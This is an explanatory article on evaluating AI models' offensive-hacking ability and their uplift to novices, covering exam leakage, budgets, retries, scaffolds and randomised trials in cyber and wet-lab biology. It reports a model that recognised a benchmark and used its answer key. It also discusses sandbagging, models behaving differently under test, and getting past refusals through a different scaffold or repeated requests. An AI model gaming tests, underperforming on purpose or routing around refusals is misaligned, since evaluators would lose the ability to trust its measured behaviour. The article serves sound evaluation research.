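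The screenshots and report that OffSec requires for the OSCP+ are a weak version of this check. The screenshots make it harder to submit a remembered flag, and the report should reveal a missing step, but a candidate could still meet both requirements by following a memorised walkthrough. When the candidate is a model, examiners can compare its full log with published solutions. A close match in unusual details would suggest recall, while dead ends followed by a sensible change of approach would suggest that the model was solving the problem.

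### When a model recognises the test

Even with new tasks and clean logs, a model may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. It inferred from the questions' unusually specific form that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, and then contaminated its own result by finding and using the answer key.

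Models don't always mention that they have recognised a test. Anthropic researchers looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity and found them in about 26% of problems on a coding benchmark and 16% of problems in a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1% for real conversations, which came from users who had agreed to share them. The signs are indirect, but they suggest that anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning will miss many cases. They don't establish that recognising the test changed the model's behaviour.

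Models can probably recognise hacking exams easily. The instructions often say that the target is vulnerable, and the goal is to retrieve a file that exists only for the exam. Recognition could raise a score, because a model that expects a planted flaw has reason to keep searching, and one that thinks the task is an exercise may be less likely to refuse. It could also lower the score if the model deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging).

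Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is how often a behaviour occurs under test-like conditions and $P_D$ is how often it occurs in ordinary use. Averaging more test runs gives a better estimate of $P_T$, but it can't reveal $P_D$.

When a model recognises a test, how far its result can be trusted depends on the claim being made. The result can still show that the model can break into this kind of machine, provided the log shows a genuine attack, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks. A claim that the model succeeds in 60% of such attacks is less secure, since its success rate may differ outside the exam. A claim that the model stays below some level is the least secure. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of test attacks, and a developer wants to show that it would succeed in fewer than 20% of real ones. If the model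 holds back in tests, so that $ED$ (its test success rate minus its real one) is $-0.15$, its real success rate is $0.10 - (-0.15) = 0.25$, and the developer's claim is false.

Measuring the differential for a hacking exam would be hard. Testers would need to present the same task in a form that the model took for ordinary work, and Vishwarupe and colleagues note that some tasks have no natural equivalent in ordinary use. A company could let a model attack a copy of its real network without calling it an exam. But the model might still recognise the test, and if it didn't, the testers would need to be very sure of their containment.

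## How time, retries, tools and human help change the score

Two testers can give the same model the same exam, with new tasks and no leaked answers, and still report very different scores. They might stop the model after an hour or after a week, and count a single attempt or the best of ten. Exam providers fix these conditions for human candidates, but with an AI system the tester chooses them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices across tests in hacking, programming, mathematics and medicine, and concluded that a score depends on the test conditions as well as on the model.

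### What an exam clock measures

With its limit of nearly 24 hours, the OSCP+ exam tests fluency and stamina as well as the ability to break into the machines. Someone who has to look up every command will run out of time. The limit also rewards the judgement to leave a machine when progress stalls and try another. Employers have good reason to care about these qualities, since clients usually pay for a fixed number of days.

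A model doesn't get tired, and it can type commands faster than any person. The hours it needs depend partly on factors unrelated to skill, such as how busy the provider's servers are. A tester could also assign a separate copy of the model to each of the three stand-alone machines, which would fit three days' work into one day.

Models do have a rough equivalent of poor stamina and poor prioritising. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing agents. In 18% of the failures, the agent lost track of something it had found earlier, such as a password. In 16% it committed too early to one line of attack, and in 12% it had trouble balancing exploration and action, such as gathering information without ever using it. A limit therefore still tests whether a model uses its effort well, but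 hours are a poor measure of that effort.

A time limit can decide whether a model passes. On Zero Energy, a cyber range built by AISI, the median solve took 15.4 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). These medians imply that under a 24-hour limit, at least six of the newer model's 12 runs would pass and at least six of the older model's 11 completed runs would fail. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, so someone who saw only the 24-hour results might think the older model was less reliable than it is.

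Whether those extra hours matter to an attacker depends on the defenders. An undetected intruder can take another day or two, but speed matters a great deal once security staff are responding. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) cites the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to spread from the first compromised machine to others, a measure called "breakout time". An exam with a 24-hour limit doesn't reproduce the time available in either situation.

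### Hours, turns, tokens and dollars

Testers of AI systems often limit something other than time, commonly the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that a model reads and writes. Each kind of limit leaves some other factor uncontrolled.

| Limit | What it fixes | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Time on the clock | Server speed, the number of copies running, time spent waiting for scans |
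| Turns | The number of times the model acts | How much it thinks before each action, and how much it does in one command |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model processes | How quickly it works, what each token costs, how much of the text is useful |
| Dollars | What the tester spends | Prices, which differ between providers and change over time |

Tokens are probably the best measure for comparing runs of one model, because they track the work done and don't depend on the servers. Dollars are more useful for thinking about attackers, who have budgets. The two Astra models' median solves cost $168 and $429, so a $200 limit would have separated their typical runs, as the 24-hour limit did, but a $500 limit would have let both finish.

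Limits in hours or turns can be converted to tokens, but only roughly. To compare their token budgets with published tests that used such limits, McFadyen and colleagues ran their own models on the same tasks and counted the tokens used by the time each run would have reached the published limit. Someone could do the same for the OSCP+, but the token count would differ between models because a faster model uses more tokens in a day.

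AISI has the most detailed results on how budgets affect hacking scores. Working with Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking ability, it gave models far more room than usual: up to 50 million tokens per attempt in its own tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. If $S$ is the success rate and $N$ the number of tokens, then over the range tested

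$$S(N) \approx a + b \log_2 N$$

where $b$ is the gain from each doubling and $a$ is a constant. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly five percentage points. Another 25 points at the same rate would take 1.25 billion tokens. The pattern can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%, and some models level off much sooner.

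Agents solved around 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. These were probably among the longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent used to solve it. It finds that the minimum number of tokens grows as a power of the human time, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1, so doubling the human time raises the minimum by a factor of about 1.6 to 2. A small budget therefore excludes the longest tasks first, and these most resemble a practical exam. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete AISI's range The Last Ones, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

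The token budget also affects estimates of how long a task models can complete. AISI measures task length by the time a person would need, and estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models it tested, this was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. From the first figure alone, a reader would think a 24-hour exam was far out of reach. The second figure is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and few people had attempted them. But the larger budget clearly raised the estimates, and newer models gained more from it than older ones did. Progress over the previous year looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

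More tokens don't raise scores on every task. On a medical question-answering benchmark, every model McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that more tokens help when a model can check its own work, which it usually can when hacking, by seeing whether the attack succeeded.

A single attempt costs little. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A thorough evaluation costs more because testers need several runs of many tasks. At $10 a run, running each of the 71 CTFs in AISI's suite five times would cost about $3,500 per model. If costs grew in proportion to tokens, a token budget 25 times larger would raise that to nearly $90,000, while an attacker interested in one target would pay perhaps $250 per attempt. A determined criminal may therefore be willing to spend more on a single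 target than an evaluator spends on any single task.

### Passing once in ten tries

If a model succeeds at an exam with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a $p = 0.3$ chance of passing the exam on each of $k = 10$ independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%. A headline saying that the model passed and a developer's statement that it usually fails could then both be true.

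AISI had a result like this in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This gives an estimate of 30% for $p$, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so an attacker with one chance might be very unlikely to succeed or more likely than not to succeed. With ten independent chances, the attacker's probability of succeeding at least once would be between about 50% and almost 100%.

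Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a model has improved. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had three successes, but two equally capable models would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved, which is better evidence of improvement.

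Researchers often report a figure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Wei and colleagues calculate it for each task from a larger number of recorded attempts, $k_0$, of which $c$ succeeded, and then average over tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{k_0-c}{k}}{\binom{k_0}{k}}$$

Pass@$k$ is one minus the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the record are all failures. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 is about 92%, but pass@8 is exactly 100%, because only seven attempts failed and any eight must include a success. A perfect pass@$k$ on one task may therefore mean only that the tester ran few attempts and $k$ was close to that number.

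Repeated attempts at an exam are often not independent. Suppose a model always solves three of ten machines and never solves the other seven. Its success rate is 30% whether it gets one attempt at each machine or ten. A model with an independent 30% chance on each attempt at any machine would solve about 97% of them, on average, if it had ten attempts at each. A single run per machine can't distinguish these two models. Later attempts can also become more likely to succeed if the model or its operator saves notes from a failed attempt and uses them in the next one.

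Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects. Someone who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can try to crack it on their own computer as often as they like. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, and a clumsy attack on a database may lead the site to block the attacker's address. OffSec's exam is closer to the first kind because it allows resets. For an attack on a monitored company, the success rate of a single attempt is usually more relevant.

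An attacker can get around that restriction by trying once at each of many companies, or by studying one target from outside, building a copy and practising on it. The copy will lack whatever the attacker couldn't see, but practising takes little effort with an AI model.

Irregular has proposed reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $60 and 30% succeed, the cost per success is $200. When the budget for each attempt is very low, the cost per success is high because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong.

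Feedback also affects the score. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that its answer had been saved. Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks in this experiment, and feedback helped most where it could guide a further search. None of the five was a hacking test, but hacking tests differ in the same way, since the OSCP+ gives no such feedback while Hack The Box's benchmark does. Testing with feedback is closer to a real attack in most cases, because attackers can usually tell when they have broken in.

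### ARTEMIS and the same models in other scaffolds

The clearest evidence on how much a scaffold matters comes from Lin and colleagues' comparison of ARTEMIS, a scaffold designed for hacking, with ten professional penetration testers. ARTEMIS placed second. The study took place on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

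In ARTEMIS, one model supervises the work and assigns tasks to other copies, up to eight at once in this study. Another component tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the software summarises the progress and starts a new session, so the agent works for much longer than most.

Each valid finding earned points for its severity, from 1 for a minor issue to 8 for a critical one, and for its technical difficulty:

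$$S = \sum_i (T_i + W_i), \qquad T_i = \begin{cases} D_i + E_i & \text{if exploited} \\ D_i - 0.2\,E_i & \text{if only confirmed} \end{cases}$$

Here $W_i$ is the severity score of finding $i$, $D_i$ is how hard it was to detect, and $E_i$ is how hard it was to exploit. A critical flaw rated 3 for both difficulties earned 14 points for someone who exploited it and 10.4 for someone who only showed that it existed.

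The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second with a score of 95.2. It submitted 11 findings, of which nine were valid. The professionals' scores ranged from 25.4 to 111.4. ARTEMIS's rank doesn't depend much on the scoring rule, since it would still have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings.

Lin and colleagues gave the same network to other scaffolds running some of the same models.

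| Scaffold | Model | Score | Professionals outscored, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, with several models taking turns as supervisor | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 0 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | 0: stalled early | 0 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 0: refused | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0: refused | 0 |

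With GPT-5 as the model, the result ranged from nothing to better than half the professionals, depending on the agent software used to run it. Part of the difference came from how long each agent kept working. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold, stopped in just under two hours. Both had a ten-hour limit, but the extra time made no difference because they stopped so early.

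On Cybench, a set of 40 CTFs, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap of about one challenge. Lin and colleagues think ARTEMIS adds planning and endurance rather than hacking knowledge, so it helps on a large network but hardly at all on a single small target. Someone who ran only short tests on isolated exam machines could wrongly conclude that the scaffold wouldn't matter on a real network.

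The interface affected which flaws the professionals and ARTEMIS found. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS missed this flaw because it struggled with graphical interfaces. It also sometimes mistook a redirect back to the login page for a successful login. But modern browsers wouldn't load one old server because of its outdated encryption, and the professionals gave up on it. ARTEMIS set its command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

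The study is an imperfect comparison of people and machines. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, so the ten-hour limit may have favoured whoever started fastest. The top professional had also examined the network from outside beforehand. Lin and colleagues designed a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the professionals worked, so the agent may have benefited from that person's experience. With two ARTEMIS runs and ten people, the exact ranking could easily change if the study were repeated.

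It also provides rare data on how holders of a practical credential perform on a live network. Five of the ten professionals, including the top scorer and the two lowest, held the OSCP, which OffSec now issues as the OSCP+. OSCP holders averaged about 59, compared with 63 for the five without it. The one person with a CPTS came fourth among the professionals. These results are very weak evidence against the exams, because the group was tiny and those without an OSCP had other credentials or a record of finding serious flaws. But they are a reason not to assume that OSCP holders all perform at a similar level, as people do when they say a model "matches an OSCP holder".

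Deng and colleagues found some evidence that scaffolds matter less as models improve. They ran five existing systems on 104 web-hacking tasks. Success rates ranged from 27% to 39% with GPT-4o, and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5, a narrower spread. They argue that many scaffolds had only made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer have.

Deng and colleagues then built a new scaffold with better tools and a way to estimate how hard each line of attack would be, so that the agent could abandon a bad one. With Claude Opus 4.5, it solved up to 91% of the tasks, compared with 61% for the best of the older systems. On a practice network of five machines under Active Directory, it took control of four, and the older systems took at most two. They designed the scaffold after studying failures on these same benchmarks, which may have inflated the gain. They also scored the best of three attempts,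 but this probably matters little, since the average on the web tasks was 89%.

The effect persists in the models of late 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% with another that used an adapter for the provider's own system, according to EconoTimes (2026). A 37-point gap on one model is a reason to distrust any exam failure from a single scaffold, although this benchmark tests puzzles rather than hacking.

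### What $36 of computing can add

A tester normally picks a scaffold and runs the exam, but an attacker can keep improving the scaffold until it works. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, measured how far an attacker could get with a small, fixed budget and no outside help except seeing whether each attack had succeeded.

They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and 36 CTFs from a high-school competition. In a standard scaffold with 20 turns, the model solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The budget was eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, which cost less than $36. They tried five ways of spending it:

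- running the agent again from the start
- allowing more turns in each attempt
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- having the model redesign its own workflow

Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate from 58% to over 81%. It beat running the agent again because the model could learn from its failures. Training on only 33 successful runs from a separate set of challenges also improved results on the test set, but training for longer made the model's attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of retrying.

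Some of the headline gain comes from retries, because the 58% is from single attempts, while the improved score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The headline gain applies to targets that an attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues expect less from the same budget when there is only one chance, because training and workflow redesign use much more computing. The model was also weak by current standards, and a model that already solves nearly every challenge has little left to gain.

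Their main recommendation holds up well despite this. Evaluators should keep increasing the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. A developer can do that before release, but it may not be enough for a model that people can download, because others can keep improving the scaffold for years after the exam.

### Hints, restarts and refusals

Lin and colleagues also tested hints on four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying strength, with one two-hour attempt at each level. It found three of the four flaws with the strongest hints, and one when told only which machine to examine. They conclude that the agent could usually carry out the attack but hadn't recognised where to look. A nudge "in the right direction", like those azisaz gave Sonnet 4.6 on the Burp Suite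 practice exams, may supply that missing skill.

Restarts have a similar effect when an exam has stages. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of completing each of three stages. Working alone, it passes

$$0.7^3 \approx 34\%$$

of the time. If the operator allows a second attempt at the whole exam, the chance of passing rises to about 57%. If the operator instead lets the model repeat any failed stage once, each stage succeeds with probability $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, and the chance of passing rises to $0.91^3$, or about 75%. An operator who restarts a stuck model from its last good position might not even think of this as help.

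Criminals will help their models too, so it is reasonable to count scores earned with human help. Such a score measures the model and the helper together, and how much it shows depends on the helper's experience. A beginner could type "keep going", but only someone with experience would know to suggest looking at the password-reset page.

Refusals can completely hide a model's ability. Claude Code and MAPTA scored zero on the university network because their models declined the task, yet the same models performed it inside ARTEMIS. A tester who recorded only the zeros would have reported that Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't find any flaws.

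This problem may get worse as safeguards improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model could therefore score lower than its predecessor on a hacking exam even if it is much better at hacking. AISI avoided this on Zero Energy by testing versions with the cyber safeguards switched off. That measures what the model can do, which matters if someone steals it or finds a way past the safeguards. A test with the safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get from the model. Evaluators should state which they measured, and ideally report both.

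Retries can weaken the protection from a high refusal rate, just as they can raise the score on any other test. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who asked ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real refusals aren't independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so repeated attempts may make success less likely.

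OffSec's tool bans can also make a model look less dangerous than it is, because attackers ignore the bans. The professionals on the university network used SQLMap, which OffSec bans, to break in, and a scanner called Nuclei to look for weaknesses. Deng and colleagues' results give some idea of how much tools help. When they added missing tool documentation and instructions to one of the older systems, its success rate on the web tasks rose from 27% to 38% with no change to the model.

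Passing without the banned tools is still good evidence of capability, since adding tools seldom makes a capable agent worse, but failing without them is much less informative. If a model passes with the tools, testers should also run the tools without the model. If a scanner finds most of the flaws by itself, the model has added little to what attackers could already do.

### What every reported result should state

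AISI asks evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues go further and recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, with the rules for submitting answers spelled out. For a practical exam, a reader needs at least the following:

- which exam and version the model took, whether it was live, retired or practice material, and when solutions became public
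- the exact model, its reasoning setting, and whether its safeguards were on
- the scaffold, the tools and documentation it provided, whether it had internet access, and which of the exam's normal rules the tester waived
- the limits on hours, turns, tokens and dollars, how much of each the model used, and how many copies ran at once
- the score at several budgets, or at least whether it was still rising when the run ended
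- the number of attempts started, completed, discarded and passed, with a confidence interval
- whether the model could reset the target, learn if an answer was right, or keep notes between attempts
- how much the tester adjusted the prompts or scaffold beforehand, and on which tasks
- every message, hint and restart from a person, and how experienced that person was
- the number of refusals, and whether they counted as failures
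- who graded the result and by what rule, with the full log available to someone who can check it

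## Do exam-style scores predict what people can do with a model?

An exam score, however thoroughly reported, describes only how a particular model performed with its scaffold and whoever helped it. Uplift is how much access to a model improves what people in general can do. The most direct way to test for it is to give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare how they do.

### What a randomised trial measures

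In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the model. With enough participants, the two groups will be about equally skilled and motivated, so a clear difference in their results probably comes from the model. If people choose for themselves, those who use AI may simply have been better at the task to begin with. A trial estimates uplift as

$$U = W - B$$

where $W$ is the success rate of people with the model and $B$ is the success rate of people with only the alternative, such as the internet. A practical exam measures neither, only the model's own success rate $S$.

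In an AI trial, people in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, and a company may update its model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both threats and recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and model. It also points out that OpenAI has used "uplift" to mean the improvement from one model version to the next, which isn't a measurement of people.

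Even a well-run trial leaves out much of what matters in an attack. Its participants are volunteers who stop when a session ends, while an attacker might keep trying for a year and recruit others. On the other hand, researchers supply the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. More time could also increase the uplift, by letting people with AI finish what they had started, or reduce it, by letting the control group catch up. A trial takes months to run and publish, and by then most of the models it tested are no longer the best available.

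### The same hacking challenges, with chatbots and with agents

RAND ran a trial of this kind for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave 157 people three attack chains, each a series of challenges that made up a complete attack. Half the participants could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

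Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced differences that large. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background.

A gain of 18 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but a trial this size can't measure it precisely. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 40 novices in each group, and that 30% finished without AI and 48% with it. The standard error of the difference would be

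$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{40}} \approx 0.11$$

and a 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to 39 points.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it helped them throughout the attack. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so the uplift from a model without safeguards might have been larger.

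Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. People in the trial had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target.

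A novice using a chatbot has to ask a useful question, understand the answer, run the commands and describe what went wrong. Claude Code does most of this itself. Even a well-run study of chatbot users can therefore go out of date within months, because it measures a way of using AI that attackers no longer need.

The agents' newer models may explain some of the difference. The retest also had no novices and no control group, so it did not measure uplift. But when a model can finish a task alone, its own success rate provides a rough lower limit on uplift. Anyone who can start the agent and leave it to work should succeed about as often as the agent does, so

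$$U \gtrsim S - B$$

On the harder chains, $B$ was close to zero, so the lower limit is close to $S$. An agent passing a practical hacking exam unaided is therefore better evidence of uplift than a chatbot's score on a written one. This argument still requires that novices can run the agent and that safeguards don't stop it. Sperisen and colleagues think installation is becoming less of an obstacle, partly because a chatbot can explain how to do it. The argument also applies only to targets like those in the test, which had no active defenders.

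### Novices at a laboratory bench

In an ordinary laboratory, a person still has to do the work, so a model's score sets no such lower limit. The best evidence there comes from the Active Site trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a relatively safe virus that can't replicate by itself.

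One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no laboratory instructions. Participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

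The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
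| Micropipetting: measuring very small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning: assembling pieces of DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification: measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of AI about one time in 40. That meets the usual standard for significance, but not the one-in-200 standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for a new causal claim. Leaving out people who stopped coming also makes the comparison less reliable, because the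 remaining groups may differ in ways that random assignment would have balanced.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, but the interval includes both a small disadvantage and a doubling. This analysis deserves less weight because they did not plan it in advance. A finer breakdown of the tasks also suggests a benefit, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

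Specialists had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events). According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

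The trial contradicts the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, since the observed difference was about −1 point, with a rough 95% interval from −9 to 6. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. Their forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which could still be right because the combined model's interval for the core tasks is 0.69 to 2.35.

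### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based biology tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI outscored experts who had the internet but no AI.

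The study was smaller than the number of tasks suggests. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 with a technical background did the programming tasks, usually one each. A few participants also found questions from two of the tests online. These weaknesses make the exact multiple uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain most of an effect this large.

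All of these tasks end in an answer or code, so a novice could gain a lot by submitting what the model produced. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with the models' help, which suggests that the novices sometimes rejected good answers or made them worse. A model's score on a written exam was therefore a reasonable guide to whether the model would help people with similar written problems. In the Active Site trial, participants had to turn the model's answer into living cells or a correctly assembled piece of DNA.

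The 4.16 figure compares accuracy on questions, while the 1.42 figure compares success at physical tasks. Differences in the people and tasks studied also contributed to the gap. But some of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were available in both studies, so the gap isn't simply due to one study having much better AI.

### Explaining the gap

The trial gives mixed support to the obvious explanation, tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if people learn techniques best by watching them. But cell culture depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the control group managed it. AI also seemed to help there. The AI group did slightly worse in molecular cloning, even though participants could choose the right DNA fragments at a computer.

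In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong, working with colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials for the cloning task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right DNA fragments. But many had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

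Judging by their last attempts, only 29 of the 56 people had used fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Counting only those 29 raises the apparent success rate of the hands-on work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice, so some of the failures that looked like poor bench skills were due to bad plans.

The 41% may be too high for everyone else, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed. Wrong advice and inexperience both seem to have mattered, but the notebooks aren't enough to separate their effects completely.

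Some biologists think inexperience is less of a barrier than people assume. Jia, Bostock, Mak and their colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. But the trial suggests that the skills were hard to acquire and combine in eight weeks, even with the laboratory and materials provided. An attacker could take longer.

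Weak prompting probably also hurt the participants' performance. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is weak evidence against the prompting explanation, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

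The trial also had low statistical power, or a low chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So even if AI had doubled the odds, the most likely result was no significant difference. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

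Low power explains why the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but not why its best estimate was so far below the one from the computer-based study. A small sample could just as easily have produced an overestimate.

Better models would probably have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts and handle poor prompts better. But GPT-6 Astra scored only 30.6% overall on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests the planning of complete cloning experiments. It left 14 of 50 protocol-development tasks unsolved, even with ten attempts at each.

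Its failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Many were slips that an experienced biologist would catch when checking the plan, so an expert could use a nearly correct plan where a novice would fail. But the benchmark covers entire workflows, while Active Site had simplified its cloning task. A model could score low on the benchmark and still give good advice on the steps where participants went wrong in 2025.

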